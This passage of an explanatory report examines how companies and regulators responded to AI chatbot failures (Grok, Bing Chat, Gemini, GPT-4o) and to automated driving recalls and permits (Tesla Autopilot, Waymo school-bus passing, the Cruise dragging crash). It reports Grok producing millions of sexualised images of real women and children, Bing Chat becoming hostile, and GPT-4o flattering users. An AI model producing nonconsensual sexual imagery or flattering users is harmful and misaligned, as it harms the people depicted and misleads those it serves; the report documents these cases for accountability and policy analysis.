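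xAI called this an isolated incident and blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Musk's own remarks complicate that. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to stop Grok from veering between left-wing views and Nazi ones by changing the system prompt. He had failed, he wrote, because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and he hoped that a newly trained model would do better. If he was right, the old instructions triggered the July posts but the tendency came from training, which xAI's repair left alone.

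It was doubtful that the failure was "isolated", since it was the second of its kind in two months and xAI had attributed both to changes in Grok's instructions. xAI had published the prompt in May, which let outsiders read the instructions but did not prevent another faulty change from going live.

### Grok's sexualised images (from December 2025)

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

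Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find images of women and judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that X had sued over earlier work, drew a random sample and used a broader definition of "sexual". Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports a third count, by the research group AI Forensics, and TechSpot (2026) reports a fourth, by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

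| Count | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |
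| Oh | Grok's images in early January | 85% were sexualised |

Much of the variation probably comes from definitions and dates. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, including pictures that person had requested. None of these methods could establish whether the people pictured had consented. Even the lowest estimate is far larger than the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held at its peak.

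The CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. The group found 101 such images in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the CCDH's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it covers a broad research category rather than a legal one.

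X tightened the rules twice in January 2026, and journalists tested the results:

- **Paying users only (8 January).** X restricted image generation by the account to subscribers. The number of images fell considerably, but subscribers could still undress people, and Grok's website continued to produce graphic images for free, as Futurism (2026) noted. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service" (The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*).
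- **No revealing edits of real people (14 January).** X announced that the account would no longer edit anyone into revealing clothing, for any user. It would also block newly generated images of real people in bikinis, but only where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The next morning, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear images of real people (Taylor Wessing (2026)).

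A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images privately. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images after reporters told it the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

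A repair aimed at the visible failure typically leaves gaps. X restricted image generation where the public could see the results, as well as requests for the garment that had become notorious. The same image model remained available through other products, and users could often get around the rule by naming a different garment.

### What regulators did about Grok

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and countries including France, India, Australia and Brazil opened investigations. Blocking was the fastest official response, and the formal cases have been much slower.

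Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. When X announced its second set of restrictions, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. Ofcom can fine a company the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, and can ask a court to block a site. As of 14 October, nine months after opening the investigation, it had reached no decision on illegal images (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that sometimes let accounts with no proof of age see pornography on X. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from legal pornography and concentrated on illegal content.

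The UK's Online Safety Act limits the case because it places these duties on services where users can encounter one another's content, as on X. A chatbot that produces an image for one person in private does not fit that description well, and in February Ofcom explained the act's limitations for chatbots.

The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*). It is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. That case was also undecided in early December. The Commission had fined X in December 2025 for separate problems with its advertising records and researchers' access to data (The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*,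 2026).

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X had already failed in its duties before the scandal. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Her evidence and the record of three public failures in a year both point to an organisational failure, which a filter for bikini images does not fix.

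### The EU ban on "nudification"

While the Commission investigated, the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) attributes the initiative to the Grok scandal. The amendment has been in force since July 2026, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

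According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the ban prohibits selling a system made for this purpose, selling one that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, and using any system to do it. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement.

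The rule on safety measures matters most for general chatbots like Grok, which weren't designed solely to undress people. Companies used to choose whether to add such safeguards, but the rule makes them a condition of selling the product. Its effect depends heavily on how regulators interpret "reasonable". If Grok had had a filter in January 2026 that stopped 99% of the 1.8 million images, about 18,000 would still have appeared. A regulator could call that filter reasonable because of its success rate or inadequate because of the number of victims. The Commission has published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

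On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). One day is too soon to judge the law, but it will be harder to enforce against the small and often anonymous operators of these sites than against xAI.

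Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old ones. Her case is strong for Grok's account on X, since the Digital Services Act already required X to reduce the risk. But that duty applies only to very large services, so the new ban adds coverage of small nudification sites and chatbots outside the large platforms.

### Two readings of Bing Chat

Bing Chat is the hardest of these cases to classify. Microsoft treated the chatbot's misbehaviour as a problem with long conversations that it could contain by capping their length. Microsoft's response supports this reading, because the company acted within days and then steadily relaxed the cap without having to restore the original limit.

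Critics such as Gwern see the episode as evidence that companies release systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Microsoft's explanation does not rule this out. Confusion might explain why a chatbot loses track of a conversation, but not why this one became hostile instead of merely repetitive. A cap can work even if nobody understands the cause. Members of the public were also already using the product when Mehdi referred to expanding "the testing".

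If long conversations caused Bing Chat's misbehavior, capping them should have been enough, and other companies' chatbots should have failed only in similar conditions. Instead, Gemini and GPT-4o failed in new ways that tests before release did not catch, as one would expect if companies cannot predict how their models will behave. Microsoft admitted after Tay that it could not fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes", and OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o update that its tests would not catch everything.

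Microsoft's patch did fix the symptom in Bing Chat, then, but the critics are right about how companies release chatbots. Unpredictability also does not excuse every failure. It was easy to foresee that Grok would be used to undress real people in images, since apps for that purpose had existed since about 2019. xAI could have prevented most of it without understanding its model any better.

### Do companies learn from each other's failures?

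Google offers the best evidence that companies learn, at least partly, from the industry's experience. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid traps it had seen in earlier image technology, including violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. But in correcting for another known problem, a lack of variety, Google created the fault that embarrassed it.

xAI had the same history to learn from and did the reverse. In August 2025, a month after the antisemitic posts, it gave Grok a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. Two companies that knew of the same hazard thus made opposite choices, probably because they wanted different reputations. A competitor's failure gives a company information, but it may still decide that the risk is worth taking.

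The evidence that failures lead to new tests is suggestive in the case of sycophancy. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported in August that every model it examined, including its own, was sycophantic to some degree, except OpenAI's o3. The GPT-4o episode may have made sycophancy a more urgent concern, but Anthropic had already studied it for years, so the exchange cannot be credited to one bad update. Companies seldom explain why they add a test, which makes it hard to trace a failure's influence on later testing.

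Legislation spreads a lesson more reliably because it does not depend on competitors' willingness to learn. The EU's rule on safety measures applies to every company that sells an image generator there, whether or not its product has ever failed. In September 2026, Ofcom told technology companies, not only X, that they had weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. No comparable rule requires companies to test chatbots for flattery before release, so OpenAI's competitors can still decide whether to copy its reforms.

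## Recalls of driving software: Tesla and Waymo

NHTSA can require a company to correct a defect in its driving software that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whereas chatbot companies make the final decision on repairs themselves. Congress designed the recall procedure in the 1960s with mechanical parts such as brakes in mind. A company can often repair faulty software in every car within weeks, but outsiders have more trouble finding out what the repair changed and whether it worked than they do with mechanical parts.

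### How a recall works

1. **Signal.** NHTSA learns of a possible defect from complaints, news stories, crash reports or petitions. Its Waymo school-bus case began with a television report. A case about a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, began with a compulsory report under the Standing General Order, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records. In September 2026, a petitioner sent the agency three links to videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).
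2. **Preliminary evaluation.** Investigators send the company detailed questions. A company that does not answer fully risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.
3. **Engineering analysis.** If the concern survives, NHTSA tests vehicles, studies more crashes and may compare the product with its competitors.
4. **Defect notice.** A company that concludes its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. If the company refuses to act, NHTSA can order a recall, which the company can contest in court. Most companies give in before then, so most recalls are formally voluntary.
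5. **Remedy.** The company repairs the defect at its own expense and reports how many vehicles it has repaired.
6. **Recall query.** If failures continue, NHTSA can open a query and may then press for a new or wider recall.

NHTSA can close a case at any stage. In April 2026, it ended an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had already updated the software, and the incidents had caused only minor damage. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* notes that closing the case did not mean NHTSA had concluded that the feature had no defect.

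A software remedy reaches almost every car. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 Teslas in the Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a garage usually miss many more cars. But the completion rate does not measure how many crashes the remedy prevented.

The company chooses the remedy, and NHTSA does not approve it beforehand. A mechanic can inspect a new brake hose, but only the company can easily see what a software update changed. The company can also alter the remedy later with another update, or fix a fault without declaring a recall, which regulators sometimes call a "stealth recall". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review noted that NHTSA did not object when Tesla improved Autopilot this way after its first fatal US crash, and argued that holding back routine safety updates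 would be unwise. Their point is fair, since people could die during a delay, but a fix outside a recall leaves no public defect notice.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer turned left across the highway. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer and Brown died. NHTSA opened an investigation by late June, according to a document on the Oregon Legislature's website.

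Tesla defended Autopilot by saying that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with it on, compared with one death for every 94 million miles across all US vehicles. One death is too few to support the comparison, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one death in 23 million miles to one in about 5 billion. The comparison was also uneven, because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, where deaths per mile are lower, and in new, expensive cars, while the national figure included motorcycles, old cars and every kind of road. Tesla's later quarterly figures on miles between crashes also left out where most of the driving took place, as techyes notes in *Nhtsa adas self driving crash data tesla*.

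In January 2017, NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect, because Autopilot's automatic braking was not designed to handle a vehicle crossing the car's path. The agency calculated that Brown should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds. It reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, sued to obtain the data and showed in 2019 that the mileage records for most of the cars were incomplete. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not have been typical, so the data did not establish whether Autosteer had made Teslas safer.

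The NTSB reached a different conclusion in September 2017. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, but also criticised Autopilot's design for allowing that inattention. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Tesla gauged attention from small forces on the steering wheel, which do not show where the driver is looking. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. All of them except Tesla had replied by early 2020.

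NHTSA and the NTSB largely agreed about the facts, but NHTSA examined whether Autopilot had malfunctioned, while the NTSB examined how people were likely to behave when it worked. The NTSB's approach is more useful for driver assistance, because a system that depends on a human supervisor can work as designed and still be dangerous if the design encourages the supervisor to stop watching.

### Who learns from a crash

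In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, uses the Williston crash to contrast what a company learns when an automated car fails with what society learns. Tesla collected data from its customers' cars and used them to improve the software, so each crash could make the fleet safer. But Tesla owned the data and decided what lessons to draw from them. Regulators, competitors and other road users learned only what Tesla disclosed or an official inquiry revealed. Stilgoe argues that governments should make companies share what they learn and let the public help decide which problems the technology should solve.

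Later events support him. In September 2016, Tesla released an update that made more use of radar and locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored repeated warnings. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the update would probably have saved Brown. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner turned on Autopilot in a newer Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida. About ten seconds later, the car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the road, and he died. Tesla had improved Autopilot after the Williston crash, but neither the software nor the driver prevented almost the same crash from happening again.

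A single similar crash after the update cannot show that the update did nothing, because nobody knows how many such crashes it prevented. Private learning also has the advantage of speed, since Tesla changed its whole fleet a year before the NTSB published its findings. Stilgoe's strongest point is that outsiders could not check Musk's claim.

### The Autopilot recall of 2023

NHTSA opened a second Autopilot investigation on 13 August 2021, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*. This time, the agency was responding to a pattern of crashes between January 2018 and July 2021, in which Teslas had hit vehicles at eleven scenes where police, firefighters or other emergency crews were at work. NHTSA later identified six more such crashes.

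The agency then widened its inquiry from emergency vehicles to drivers' attention. The Washington Times (2024) gives its totals for three types of crash:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car was on a slippery road.
- In 111, the driver had turned off the automatic steering by accident.

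At least 13 of the crashes NHTSA examined killed someone and apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it said that Autopilot was easy to turn on and did so much of the driving that people trusted it, but that it only weakly checked whether they were paying attention. Regulators concluded that the name was part of the problem. Competitors more often used words such as "assist" or "team", according to storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*.

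NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in a series of meetings beginning in October 2023. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but filed a recall on 12 December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla five months later, describes the remedy's five parts and several of their limitations.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A driver turns off the steering without noticing, while cruise control stays on | A new setting turns off both together, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; the driver can change it, even while driving |
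| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as they turn on Autopilot | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed how sensitive this monitoring is |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after Autopilot has shut itself off three or five times, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera | Acts only after repeated inattention |
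| Drivers overlook warnings on the screen | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

### Did the Autopilot remedy work?

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query. Its reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. Three types of crash had continued. In nine cases the car hit something in front of it, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally turned off the steering.

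No warning system prevents every crash, so twenty crashes do not by themselves show that the remedy failed. NHTSA also needed to know how far people had driven with the remedy, and it asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without it.

The agency's own test provides more direct evidence. Its technicians covered the cabin camera, as a driver avoiding monitoring might, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce skidding and high-speed crashes in turn lanes, two problems NHTSA had already raised with the company. The agency wanted to know why Tesla had not made these updates part of the recall.

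As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after opening the query. Tesla has since moved many customers to Full Self-Driving, a more capable driver assistance system that the query does not cover. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of that system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. When an investigation is slow, its findings can come after many drivers have switched to different software.

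Independent testers have also found Tesla's attention warnings weak. In early 2024, Consumer Reports tried a car with the recall update and found that the driver could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered or while looking away from the road. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 driver assistance systems and gave 11 of them, including Autopilot, its lowest mark. It had tested Tesla's software from before the recall, so Autopilot's rating applies to the original safeguards, not the update. The ratings also show that weak monitoring was common in the industry, although only Tesla had to recall its system over the crashes NHTSA had investigated.

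In a later study by the same institute, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned how long they could ignore the road before a warning escalated, and responded just in time while spending more of the drive on other things. More frequent warnings may not solve this problem, because drivers can learn to respond to them without paying attention to the road. The study was small and used older software, so it cannot establish how most drivers behave now.

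### The Benavides verdict

A jury can consider questions that a recall leaves open, such as whether the company misled its customers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

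In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The jury accepted that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla stressed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

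The verdict may not survive the appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the appeals court to overturn it, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that the name and marketing misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

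If the verdict survives, it will give manufacturers a financial reason to prevent foreseeable inattention, which NHTSA's recall only partly did. But it does not establish which safeguards would be enough. McGee's car also predated the 2023 remedy, so the jury did not judge the current warnings.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's recall concerned the software's own driving rather than a driver's attention. In the United States, traffic must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, since children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. The agency wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*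 (2025) that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, soon confirmed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped buses. By late November, the school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. NHTSA's Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it would comply. In January, the district was still asking Waymo to stop during those hours.

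Waymo chose to repair the software instead. It described the cause in its defect notice, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the road.

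| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release across much of its fleet |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later attributes to the defect |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the notice, covering 3,067 vehicles |

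Waymo had thus repaired every car more than three weeks before it filed the notice. The recall did not change how the cars drove, but it created a public record of the defect's cause and the date of the fix, which later allowed NHTSA to question whether the fix had worked.

Early signs suggested that the software update had not solved the whole problem. The district's lawyer complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated the software (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. But Austin recorded a 20th violation by 1 December and had 23 by late January, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).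 If any of the Atlanta violations took place before August, the defect Waymo described cannot explain them.

Even the original Atlanta incident may have had another cause. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the car failed to detect the signals, rather than detecting them and driving on.

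### The remote agent's answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident after the fix that involved a human remote assistance agent. On the morning of 12 January in Austin, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. Three human drivers passed the bus. The robotaxi then sent the agent, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

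The software had stopped the car correctly, so a patch to its stopping logic could not have prevented this violation. The failure was in the procedure that let a remote employee clear the car to drive on. Waymo relied on a human as a safeguard, as Uber had in its test car, but this employee had only a question and the car's camera images to go on. The NTSB has not said why the employee got it wrong. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes any school bus, or forbid employees to authorise passing one.

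Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, which gives some support to Waymo's argument that people also do badly in this situation. Its chief safety officer said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for* (2025)), but the company did not publish the comparison. A better average also would not make it acceptable to leave a known fault in place.

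Waymo also emphasised that no collisions had occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid children as they passed a bus. This ability reduces the risk but does not prevent every collision. In Santa Monica, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car, and the Waymo robotaxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Passing a bus while children cross is therefore a serious event when near misses are judged by the harm they could credibly have caused.

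### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that "a majority of incidents occurred after" 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had finished the remedy (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The safety engineer Philip Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem.

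Both statements can be true if the later incidents all happened between November and March, or if they continued without citations. A city issues a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the violation and someone follows it up. The first incident in Waymo's defect notice, for example, drew no citation. At least one violation came late in March, in an Austin incident on the 25th that the NTSB is investigating (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

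NHTSA has not published its incident totals, which it marked confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin had already recorded 19 of its 23 known violations by late November 2025, so most of the incidents could hardly have come after the fix if NHTSA had counted only Austin's. It must have counted other incidents, perhaps from Waymo's own records or from later months.

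The agency requested most of the information that could settle the matter in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter it sent to Waymo in December 2025. With updated answers, it could compare four things:

- **Dates.** A list of incidents by week would show whether they stopped in March or only the citations did.
- **Citations.** Knowing which incidents led to a citation, and in which city, would show how many violations the police and school cameras miss.
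- **Encounters.** The number of times the cars met a stopped school bus would turn counts into rates. Schools close for the summer, so a quiet July means little.
- **Causes.** The software version and any request to a remote agent would help to separate the original defect from other failures.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of encounters matters. Suppose that Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week. In the nine weeks before the fix, they illegally passed 20 of 27,000 buses. In the next 25 school weeks, they passed 30 of 75,000. Although 60 percent of the incidents came after the fix, the rate fell from 0.74 to 0.40 per thousand encounters. A statistical test would be needed to tell whether chance could explain such a fall.

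Even a lower rate would not prove the remedy was adequate. Waymo said it had identified and corrected a specific error, so that error should have disappeared. If cars later stopped and then drove on because the software again classed them as being in the way, the fix failed. If the later incidents involved remote agents or hidden signals, the fix may have worked but covered too little. In its December letter, NHTSA asked about any passing of a school bus with its stop arm out, which is broader than the defect Waymo recalled, so judging the remedy requires a breakdown of incidents by cause.

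### What the remedies left alone

Tesla and Waymo both fixed only part of what their critics thought was wrong. Tesla's recall made Autopilot demand more of the driver, whereas NHTSA had blamed a mismatch between those demands and a design that encouraged people to trust the system. Tesla could have removed the mismatch by restricting Autopilot to suitable highways, as the NTSB had asked in 2017, or by changing the name, but the recall did neither. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing in early 2026, but only after the state had threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars.

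Waymo treated its failure as an isolated fault. Its remedy was narrower than Tesla's, and the cause of the failure was better defined. The company named the software release, explained the error and changed the behaviour of every car. An engineer could test that repair by replaying the incidents in simulation, which is much easier than finding out whether millions of drivers are paying attention.

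More broadly, the failure happened because Waymo's testing before release did not catch a change in one part of the software that disrupted another. OpenAI had a similar problem when individually harmless-looking changes combined to make GPT-4o flatter its users. The remedy in Waymo's notice is only new software, with no change to how the company tests releases or supervises its remote agents. In May 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). A series of recalls does not prove that Waymo's testing is poor, because a company that drives millions of miles will keep meeting unusual situations. It would be more worrying if new releases kept breaking behaviour that used to work, as the August release did. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it monitors its cars' compliance with school-bus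 laws and how it changes the system its remote agents use. The NTSB intends to recommend ways to prevent similar incidents, but Waymo will not have to follow them.

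## Permits and operating limits: Cruise and Waymo in California

To order a recall, NHTSA must find that a vehicle has a defect. California can act sooner because companies need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on its roads. If the DMV judges that a company's cars endanger people, it can suspend the permit until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Under the regulations that applied in 2023, the DMV had to suspend a testing permit at once if public safety required it. It could also suspend one over any "act or omission" by the company that made its testing an unreasonable risk, which allowed it to act against a company for hiding information as well as for how its cars drove.

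### Two agencies, two permissions

The DMV's permits set where and in what conditions driverless cars may operate, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must approve passenger service. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The following August, after the DMV had approved a larger area and a new type of vehicle, the CPUC accepted Waymo's plan for keeping passengers safe in both in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

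Either agency can therefore halt a robotaxi service, and both rely on the company running it for much of what they know about it. That reliance failed badly with Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with officials after the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

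At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

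The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its software had tracked her accurately until the first collision but lost track of her at times as she tumbled. The robotaxi began to brake only about a quarter of a second before hitting her and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

After the collision, an attentive human driver would have stayed where he was. The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Its lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) had detected only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after this kind of side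 collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

The car stopped after 20 feet only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software wrongly attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a faulty sensor. Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

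### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had driven on after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's first meeting with officials. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. Their staff planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions. Nobody from Cruise raised the dragging unprompted at any of that day's meetings.

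| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | When the audience received the full account |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played or tried to play the full video, over a poor internet connection | Not at the meeting |
| NHTSA | The same; its first two written reports left out the dragging | Full video that afternoon; written account on 2 November |
| DMV | The same, by Cruise's account | Full video on 13 October |
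| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video several times without trouble | At the meeting, when they asked about the car's second movement |
| CPUC | Telephoned, without mentioning the second movement | Full video on 19 October |
| Journalists | Showed a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit her | Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |

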